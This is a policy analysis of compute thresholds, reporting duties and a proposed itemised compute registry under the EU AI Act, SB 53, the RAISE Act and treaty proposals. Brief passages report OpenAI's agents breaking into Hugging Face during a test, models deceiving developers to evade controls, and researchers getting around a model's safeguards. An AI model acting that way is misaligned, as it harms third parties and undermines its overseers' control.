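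In the Kumar and Manning forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run would keep capturing about 14 to 16 models a year, few enough for one regulator to handle. Based on Grok 4, that threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 operations. Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 would be above it, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would make a developer's status depend on what its rivals do. One company's very large run could immediately release several others from their duties, even if the resulting model was mediocre. Most developers also do not know how much compute the largest run used, because the company behind it may not publish the figure. A regulator could reduce both problems by announcing a reference figure once a year and keeping it fixed until the next announcement. The Commission is better placed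 than California to do this because it already receives notifications from providers above 10^25.

SB 53 gives some guidance on choosing between these designs by requiring the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A fixed threshold does well on all three criteria, and a yearly figure announced in advance does nearly as well. A relative threshold that changes mid-year does badly.

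**Adjusting for better algorithms.** Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which multiplies the operation count by the efficiency of the training method. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, using methods four times as efficient as those of a reference year, would have an effective total of 8 × 10^25. This measure tracks capability more closely and answers much of Hooker's objection. But it requires an agreed figure for each developer's efficiency, which companies treat as a trade secret and could easily understate, so for now it may suit research better than law.

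California's revenue test applies only to developers already covered by the compute line. A legislature could go further and cover every capable model from a company that spends heavily on AI, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. That would include distilled models and models whose ability comes from computation at the time of use. It would also address the French and German complaint more directly than raising the line would, because small European firms would be exempt. But like SB 53's revenue test, it would regulate a dangerous model less strictly if a small company made it.

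The Commission probably could not add a company test on its own, because Article 51(3) lets it amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators, but not add a condition about the provider's revenue. Parliament and the Council would have to change the Act. Heim and Koessler prefer to add tests of what a model can do and counts of how many people use it. These fit the existing text much better, because the Commission may already consider both when it designates a model.

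## What must a developer tell each government, and when?

Governments rely mostly on developers to report which models have crossed a compute threshold. The EU requires providers to send the Commission a compute figure, often before training starts. The US federal rules would have required developers to report regularly on planned and current training runs. California's SB 53 requires neither notice of a training run nor a compute figure, so the state learns about a model mainly from what its developer discloses about the model's risks.

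### The notice to Brussels

Article 52's two-week deadline can start when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or when its provider learns that it will. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the second case to be the usual one, since the provider should already have an estimate of training compute before pre-training starts. The duty arises when the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, even if the provider is not certain.

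The amount of warning depends on how early the provider makes its estimate. A provider that makes its estimate on 1 March for a run starting on 1 June has to notify by 15 March. One that makes it the day before training starts can notify almost two weeks into the run and still be on time.

A provider's notice to the Commission has to give the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider reached it, including any approximations. Two figures suggest more precision than the Commission requires, because it allows a 30% margin, so a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could stand for anything from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. Rounding can also hide that an estimate is just above the 10^25 threshold, since 1.04 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25. The description of the method is probably more useful to the Commission than the second digit, because it would show,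 for example, whether a provider had left out its synthetic data.

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier reports the compute of its own modification, because that is the compute that triggered its duty to notify. A company that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B further would exceed a third of the original model's compute. It would report 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the finished model took about 5.3 × 10^25 in total.

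Under the notification rules, a provider does not have to send a new figure when later training raises the compute total of a model it has already notified. The new total goes in the technical documentation, which the provider must keep up to date. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, this documentation covers computational resources and energy consumption, and the provider gives it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies. Providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 must also keep this documentation unless the open-source exemption applies, so the Commission can obtain compute figures for many models that providers do not have to notify.

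The duty concerns models for the Union market, and the Commission counts a model that a company uses only in internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others. This narrows the gap for private parent models described earlier. A company that ran part of a European service on an unreleased model would have to notify the Commission of that model. It is less clear whether using a model only to train a smaller one counts as such a process.

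### The list the Commission has not published

The public list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires still does not appear to exist, sixteen months after the duties began. The European Commission's web page for Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. When its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission published a different list that is easy to confuse with this one. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announces the names of more than 180 organisations that signed a code on labelling AI-generated content.

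The AI Office probably has its own working list of providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these providers received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. To send those questions, the Office must have known or assumed which providers were in the tier. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that represents model providers in the EU, so he is well placed to know what they received.

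Article 52 sets no deadline for publishing the list. This may explain the delay better than the article's protection for trade secrets, since the name of a model already on sale is hardly confidential. The public would learn little about compute even from a complete list, because the article does not require the Commission to publish the figures.

### What Washington would have received

Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to collect information from developers "on an ongoing basis". Section 4.2(a) covered current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, and the security measures protecting it; who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them; and the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, developers had to report results from tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and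 self-replication. The list did not include the number of training operations, but owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

Under BIS's proposal, companies would have notified BIS by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October of any run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions on the order's three subjects and on other safety and security matters, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after a report, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that. Companies would have had to tell BIS that a run was above the threshold, but not necessarily by how much unless BIS asked.

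When a company plans a run at short notice, quarterly reporting is slower than the EU's two-week deadline. If a company decided on 20 April to start training in May, BIS would have learned of the run on 15 July, when it might be nearly over. But quarterly updates would have shown BIS when a company dropped or enlarged a plan, whereas Article 52 requires only a single notice.

Companies probably filed some reports before President Trump revoked the order. The survey that BIS sent in January 2024 was mandatory, and three days later the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report. BIS later called the exercise a pilot. Commerce has not published the replies or the names of the recipients, and the Act restricts disclosure of confidential business information. The replies may have been mostly about plans, security and smaller models. BIS's later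 estimate of how many companies were above its thresholds started at zero, and BIS would have had little reason to start there if it had received a clear report of a run above 10^26.

### What California receives

SB 53's filing duties are in sections 22757.12 and 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code. Neither section requires a developer to announce a training run, before or after it starts, or to state how many operations it used to train a model. A company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a run, but it does not have to file anything that day.

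A frontier developer first has to disclose a particular model when it deploys it. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish a transparency report on its website. The report gives the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may put this information in a system card, which many of them already publish with a new model. Companies also publish system cards for smaller models, so a transparency report does not reliably show that a model passed 10^26 operations.

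Large frontier developers also have to publish their safety framework and send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They send the summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. Companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, so the state may first learn of a model from this confidential filing. The summary can omit the size of the training run.

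Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An incident counts only if someone dies or is hurt because model weights were stolen or tampered with, or because the developer lost control of a model; if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Nobody was reported hurt, so OpenAI's duty to report to California would depend on whether the agents had deceived it and how much the episode raised catastrophic risk. Only large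 frontier developers face civil penalties, of up to $1 million for each violation.

**Federal rules as a substitute.** California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter and it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal rule need not require any report to California. A developer that tells the office it intends to follow the designated rule counts as complying with the state's incident section as long as it follows that rule. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it violates California law.

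This substitution applies only to section 22757.13, which covers incidents. A developer would still have to meet its duties under section 22757.12, which cover the transparency report, the safety framework and the internal-use summaries. A federal register of training runs would not qualify by itself, because the test is about incident reporting. There is also little to designate so far, since the FRONTIER Act is only a bill and Executive Order 14409 arranges voluntary early access to models.

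### New York's registration

Unlike California, New York requires large frontier developers to register with the state. Under the amended RAISE Act, they must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services that identifies the company and its owners. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register from November, although the act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

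The register covers companies, not models or training runs. A start-up with $10 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations does not have to register, because the duty depends on the $500 million revenue test. The department could probably use its rule-making power to ask registered companies for compute figures. If it did, New York would be the first American state to collect them.

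### What the Commission can demand since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026 the Commission could not penalise a provider that ignored Article 52. It can now request information, demand access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its own account of its new powers. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or, for providers with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. The Commission says it will begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its powers where those are not enough.

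For compute, the Commission's important power is to request information. Article 91 lets it ask for the technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance, so it can ask about compute even when a provider never sent a notice. This power does not help when the Commission does not know a model exists. To learn of such models, it depends on other people, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

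The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler, or 29 August according to Mondaq. They were titled "Simple request for information", which may have misled some recipients into thinking a reply was optional. Companies do not have to answer a simple request when the Office is investigating finished AI systems rather than the models inside them, though they can be fined for a misleading reply. But Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that providers of general-purpose models can be fined just for refusing a request.

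None of the published accounts of these requests mentions training compute, so the Commission does not seem to have used the power to check a compute figure yet. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission has also given lower priority to the method for estimating energy consumption. Providers therefore lack a common way to calculate one of the few figures that could reveal that a training run's compute was understated.

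A government that relies on companies' reports can miss a lot. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about safety incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Training compute should be easier to report completely, since a company is unlikely to use thousands of chips for months without knowing it.

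### One run under each rule

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue decides on 1 March 2027 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Training starts on 1 June and ends on 1 September, and the company releases the model in Europe and the United States on 1 November.

The Commission would receive a notice with a compute figure by 15 March. If the BIS proposal had become law, the company would have reported to BIS on 15 April. New York would have the company's registration but no information about the run. California could receive a confidential summary in the autumn if the company used the model internally and assessed the risk. Otherwise, California's first document about the model would be the public transparency report on 1 November, more than seven months after the notice to the Commission.

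| Filing | Trigger | Moment | Recipient | Compute figure? | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Model passes, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of crossing or of knowing | Commission | Yes, with the method | Confidential; the model's name belongs on a public list |
| EU technical documentation | General-purpose model, with an open-source exemption | On request | AI Office | Yes | Confidential |
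| EU incident report | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay | AI Office | No | Confidential |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Model above 10^26 operations, or a large cluster | Ongoing | Commerce | Not listed for models; total power for clusters | Confidential |
| BIS proposal (never in force) | Run above 10^26, current or planned within six months, or a large cluster | Quarterly | BIS | Only that the run is above the line, unless BIS asked | Confidential |
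| SB 53 transparency report | New or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | The public | No | Public, with redactions |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Large frontier developer's risk assessment | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No | Confidential |
| SB 53 incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the urgent case | No | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
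| RAISE registration | Being a large frontier developer | From November 2026 | New York Department of Financial Services | No | Unclear |

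## Could one registry hold filings made under all these rules?

One registry could hold the compute figures for all these laws if developers filed the number of operations used at each stage of developing a model, and officials calculated each law's total from those entries. Copies of today's filings would not be enough, because among the laws in force only the EU's requires a compute figure. A registry also could not remove every difference between the laws, since some concern revenue, timing or a regulator's judgement rather than how operations are counted.

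### National registries, and an agency above them

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, published a call for national registries of large generative models. It proposed a threshold at or slightly above GPT-4's approximate capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so a compute threshold set at that level would fall between the European and Californian ones.

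McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out a full design. A developer would register a model before releasing it to the public if the model met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 training operations;
- at least 10^14 training tokens;
- at least 10^12 active parameters;
- at least 10^23 training operations, with data or abilities in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

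The example values are set so that no model released before January 2024 would qualify. The registry entry would also describe the model's hardware, security and test results. Developers would not need a licence or have to meet a safety standard.

Each country would run its own registry. McKernon and colleagues hope that countries will recognise one another's registrations, so that a developer files only once, and that they might eventually share a single registry. California could recognise an EU filing, but the European Commission could not recognise a Californian transparency report because it contains no compute figure.

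Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to oversee the national systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would harmonise countries' notification rules and monitor whether countries applied them. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a strong reason to take part.

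### Treaty lines a thousandfold apart

Some researchers want a treaty that would restrict or forbid AI training based on how much compute it uses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty based on a compute threshold, but the proposals differ widely on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four concentrate on verification and do not specify a threshold. The other four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2023) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

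| Proposal | Oversight begins | Ban begins | Other lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 (monitoring) | 10^24 | Ban on post-training above 10^23; monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None given | 10^25 | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 (licence) | 10^27 | Licence for modifications that raise capabilities; licence from 10^17 FLOP/s and ban from 10^19 |
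| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 (licence) | 10^27 | Licence from 10^18 FLOP/s and ban from 10^20 |

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. They set its compute thresholds low because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they think a threshold that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both figures are below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the treaty would ban training on that scale.

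*Article IV*, a draft clause on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same operation counts. A country would have to report every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to a new international agency before the run began. The report would include all the training code and an estimate of the total operations, and the agency's staff would get supervised access to the data. If the agency did not answer within 30 days, the run could go ahead. The agency could extend that period as often as it liked, although countries could appeal against excessive delay. The EU requires much less in its notice, and a provider can start training without waiting for an answer.

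### One shared number

The simplest registry, which would compare one compute figure for each model with every law's threshold, would work only if all filings counted the same operations. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^24 operations to pre-train a model, 2.5 × 10^24 for later training, and 2.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. If the registry recorded only pre-training, the model would appear well below the EU's threshold, although its total under EU rules, 1.1 × 10^25, is above it.

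Adopting the EU's broad count for everyone would fix that, but in California a developer could object that the figure included compute for synthetic data, which SB 53 leaves out. A single total also can't show whether a model has passed a separate post-training threshold, such as the 10^23 operations that Scher and colleagues propose.

Legislators could solve this by agreeing on one definition of training compute. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this within the United States because it copies California's definitions, but it would also copy the uncertainty about synthetic data.

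### Entry at the lowest line

A registry could instead admit every model above the lowest threshold in any of the rules and let each regulator pick out the ones it needs. With the treaty proposals included, that threshold is 10^22 operations. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of that size takes about 7,000 H100-hours, which cost $12,500 at the 2024 rental price. Sixteen H100s would finish it in 18 days. A small company or a university department could afford that, so the registry would fill up with models that no regulator needs.

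No country has adopted any of these treaties. Without them, the lowest threshold for a systemic-risk or frontier model is the EU's 10^25, and the number of models is manageable. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 implies about 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26, which only the EU's rules would cover. If a single registry used the EU's threshold, a company that trained one of these models in California and never offered it in Europe would have to file even though no law covered its model.

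A registry with this entry threshold would also miss some models that regulators care about. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model of any size as posing systemic risk. Executive Order 14110 covered biological models from 10^23 operations. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model can become an EU provider by adding 3.3 × 10^24 operations if it cannot learn or estimate the original's compute. The last of the four conditions that McKernon and colleagues propose would catch some of these models, but only if the developer recognised that the model's field was dangerous.

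### An itemised compute record

Both designs fail because they apply a legal rule before the developer has filed anything. One decides in advance what to count, and the other decides whom to include. An itemised compute record would instead hold the quantities from which officials can apply any of the rules. For each model, the developer would file:

- the name, version, developer and dates, with links to the records of any models whose weights it reuses, that taught it, or that wrote its training data;
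- the operations spent on each stage, and who carried them out;
- the method behind each figure, with its inputs (active parameters and tokens, or chips, hours and utilisation);
- a margin of error for each figure.

The registry's software would then calculate one total for each law, using a published rule. Developers would not write the totals themselves.

McKernon and colleagues come close to this. In their summary they list compute for training, retraining and post-training, but in their detailed recommendation they ask for one figure that adds them together. They would also collect the numbers of active parameters and tokens, so officials could check the pre-training figure with the rule of thumb.

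Separate entries would let officials change a rule without asking anyone to file again. If New York's Department of Financial Services decided that operations used to generate synthetic data count under the RAISE Act, the software could add them to every New York total and show which developers had crossed the threshold.

Links between models prevent double counting. If a company merges two models that it built on the same base, the software can follow both links back to the base and count the base's operations once.

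### The record applied to an invented model

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 operations. A private model with a trillion active parameters generated half of those tokens, which took another 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The company's remaining work brings the total to 1.45 × 10^26.

| Stage | Operations | EU | SB 53, without synthetic data | SB 53, with synthetic data |
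|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 2.5 × 10^25 | Counts | Left out | Counts |
| Evaluations | 0.5 × 10^25 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Abandoned research | 3 × 10^25 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
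| **Total for the law** | | **1.1 × 10^26** | **8.5 × 10^25** | **1.1 × 10^26** |

The EU total is eleven times the threshold for systemic risk. The model passes that threshold before pre-training starts, because generating the synthetic data alone took two and a half times that number of operations.

In California, if SB 53 is interpreted as counting the synthetic data, the company is a frontier developer and has all the duties of one. Otherwise, it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law.

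Few models would be in this position. If synthetic data adds 29% to the rest of a model's training compute, as it does here, the two readings give different results only when the rest is between 7.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If a registry calculated both totals, California could see how many models the choice of reading affects.

Under the Commission's 30% allowance, the true figure behind the lower total of 8.5 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 6.0 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, so the company could be above California's line even on the reading that favours it. Giving a separate margin for each stage can sometimes settle whether it is. Suppose the company logged its tokens and knows its pre-training and fine-tuning compute to within 10%, but its reinforcement learning compute only to within 40%. The largest possible errors are then 6 × 10^24, 5 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^24 respectively. Even if all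 three estimates are too low by that much, the total is 9.95 × 10^25, just below the line.

McKernon and colleagues would require every compute figure to be within 10% of an independent assessment, which would also settle this case. But the two standard methods of estimating compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so the developer and the assessor would first have to agree on a method.

If the company posted its synthetic data online, the EU total would fall to 8.5 × 10^25. The higher Californian total would stay at 1.1 × 10^26, because SB 53 makes no exception for public data. The record therefore needs to include whether the data is public and when it became so.

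Suppose a second firm fine-tunes the finished model with 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 27% of the original training total if the total is counted as 1.1 × 10^26, but 35% if it is counted as 8.5 × 10^25, so the firm has to know what the total includes before it can apply the EU's one-third criterion. The registry could tell the firm whether it exceeds one third without disclosing the total. Registry staff would have to limit repeated queries, because a rival could work out the total by trying one number after another.

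### Which differences arithmetic can settle

Itemised entries are enough when two rules differ only in which operations they add up. They can handle differences over synthetic data and evaluations, and a separate line for post-training. They also work for BIS's proposal, which set its threshold for a single run, as long as the developer files each run with its own dates. Software can also handle differences in how rules count arithmetic if all developers count a multiply-and-add as two operations and report integer arithmetic separately. A company that knows its figure to within 10% also meets the Commission's 30% standard, and the software can round the figure to the two significant figures the Commission wants.

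Software can calculate a total under each reading of SB 53, but only a court, a legislature or (in New York) a regulator can decide which reading applies.

Governments would have to agree on what counts as one model. According to McKernon and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models at publication and grew to at least fifty. They would let one entry cover a family and describe its largest or most capable member. A new version would need its own full entry if it exceeded that member by 20%, and a version released more than two years after registration would start a new family. The European Commission sets no time limit, so a version released three years later would start a new family under McKernon and colleagues' proposal but count as the same model in the EU.

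A registry could give each released set of weights its own identification number, then group the numbers separately under each law. That works for California, whose text supports separate compute totals. But the EU has not settled how to treat sibling versions of a model, so the software would have no EU rule for grouping them.

If a modified frontier model has no frontier developer under SB 53, nobody would have a duty to file a record for it. An itemised record cannot create that duty, but legislators could, by requiring whoever releases the modified version to file a record of its own training stage and link it to the original model's record.

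**What a registry can only store.** Some legal facts do not follow from any count of operations. A registry can attach them to a model or company with a date and the name of the authority, and no more:

- The Commission's designation of a model is a decision about capability or reach.
- Revenue belongs to the company and its affiliates, and changes every year.
- The EU wants its notice before training, while California's public report comes at release. A registry can hold both but can't make a Californian duty start earlier.
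- California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI disclose whether they use synthetic data, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, but not how many operations it took to generate.

Two American export controls from 2026 fit even less well. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that on 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Two weeks later a second letter exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5 but did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. Nobody could have predicted either letter from a compute figure. The November rule on remote access applies its limit to one data centre or several linked ones, according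 to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a registry of models would have no entry to attach it to.

### Burden and secrecy

McKernon and colleagues concede that frequent or detailed reports could slow development and discourage companies from filing. They would therefore ask mainly for information that companies already have, and require updates twice a year instead of the quarterly updates BIS proposed. An itemised record would require more information than their design. Companies that sell in the EU need most of the same figures anyway to calculate their cumulative totals, but compiling them would be new work for other companies.

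The EU's rule on training data gives some evidence about whether small developers could cope with disclosure rules. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five of the summaries that the AI Act requires. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. By March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that well-funded laboratories could do what small teams had managed, and this is hard to dispute. It is less clear whether the large companies were refusing to comply, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone and older models have until August 2027.

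Secrecy is a stronger objection to an itemised record than to a single total. A competitor could learn a lot about how a company builds its models from the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning and the amount of synthetic data. Developers already complain about AB 2013 because they regard how they select and process data as a trade secret, and the law does not specify how detailed the required public summary must be.

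Supporters would keep the registry confidential. McKernon and colleagues want governments to run it directly, with little outsourcing. The agency in the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty could share information about a declared run only to show that the run broke the rules. If records were itemised, the registry could also limit what each authority sees, for example by giving New York a total and the Commission every stage that EU law counts. Confidentiality laws would restrict what one authority could pass to another.

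In *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part report, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose hardware that would let a company prove a claim about its compute without showing how it trained the model. An auditable processor would monitor each AI chip from inside a casing that reveals tampering. It could count operations across many chips and report only the result. They want the hardware ready by 2027, but estimate that chips with it built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Devices added to existing chips would be quicker to deploy but easier to detach. A registry that opened in the next few years would have to rely on ordinary confidentiality.

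### Gaming and false entries

Separate entries give a company a new way to manipulate its totals, by moving operations from one label to another. The company in the worked example could relabel 2 × 10^25 of its synthetic data operations as abandoned research. Its higher Californian total would then fall from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25, putting it below the threshold on either reading.

Officials could make relabelling harder by also collecting the excluded work. The entries should then add up to everything the company's chips did for the project, 1.45 × 10^26 operations, which officials could compare with cloud records. If the company filed only the stages that the EU counts, 24% of the chips' work would be unexplained. McKernon and colleagues would object that a registry should collect only what it needs. A reasonable compromise would be one combined entry for excluded work, here 3.5 × 10^25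 operations. That entry would not reveal relabelling by itself, but inspectors would know to check the excluded work.

Developers could also abuse the family rule. A developer could release two versions in succession, each with 19% more compute than the last, and add 42% in total without filing a full entry. The twice-yearly updates should catch this eventually. McKernon and colleagues foresee that companies will put unrelated models into one family, and propose discouraging this by holding every model in a family to the strictest requirement that applies to any of them.

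A registry would also be of little use if companies filed false figures or nothing at all. McKernon and colleagues propose fining these companies a percentage of turnover and requiring business customers to check that a model is registered before using it. Unregistered models would then lose sales, which would push companies with customers to file. But the check would not show that the figures are true, and it would put no pressure on a secret project without customers.

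Koopmanschap and Barten examine whether satellites, electricity records and informants could reveal an undeclared data centre. They find that a site with the power of 10,000 H100s or more is mostly detectable, chiefly by its cooling equipment, unless its owner hides it. At 1,000 H100s the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the installation fits in a 12-metre container. They cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

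Undeclared runs are harder to spot at lower thresholds. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100s, so its data centre should be visible, but a 90-day run of 10^25 needs only about 3,200 and could escape notice. A site with 10,000 H100s would pass the strictest treaty's 10^24 limit in about three days, so that treaty is the hardest to enforce by looking for large data centres. Belfield proposes controlling the supply of chips, so that only companies that submit to oversight can accumulate enough of them, and having auditors send cryptographic challenges to random chips to check whether they are busy with an undeclared run.

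### Building institutions around a weakening measure

McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every eight or nine months. On that trend, an ability that took 10^26 operations when they published in September 2024 would take about a tenth as many in December 2026. Aguirre also expects caps on compute to become less relevant as algorithms improve, or to need tightening. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart discuss this goal only for large pre-training runs, but concede that much of the danger will probably come from post-training or from the use of finished models. A common registry built around training operations might make it harder for the governments involved to move to a better measure.

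*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using broad capability tests as a guide. If a model matched the earlier state of the art with less compute, the panel would have grounds to change the threshold. It would keep a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Once capability tests are good enough, McKernon and colleagues would add them to the entry conditions or replace the proxies with them.

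The itemised record makes part of this easier, because its entries do not depend on any threshold and the software can compare old totals with a new threshold. Changing the rule for which models enter the registry is harder. If a registry admitted models from 10^25 operations and governments later lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24, the models between those figures would have no records, and their developers might not have kept the logs needed to create them.
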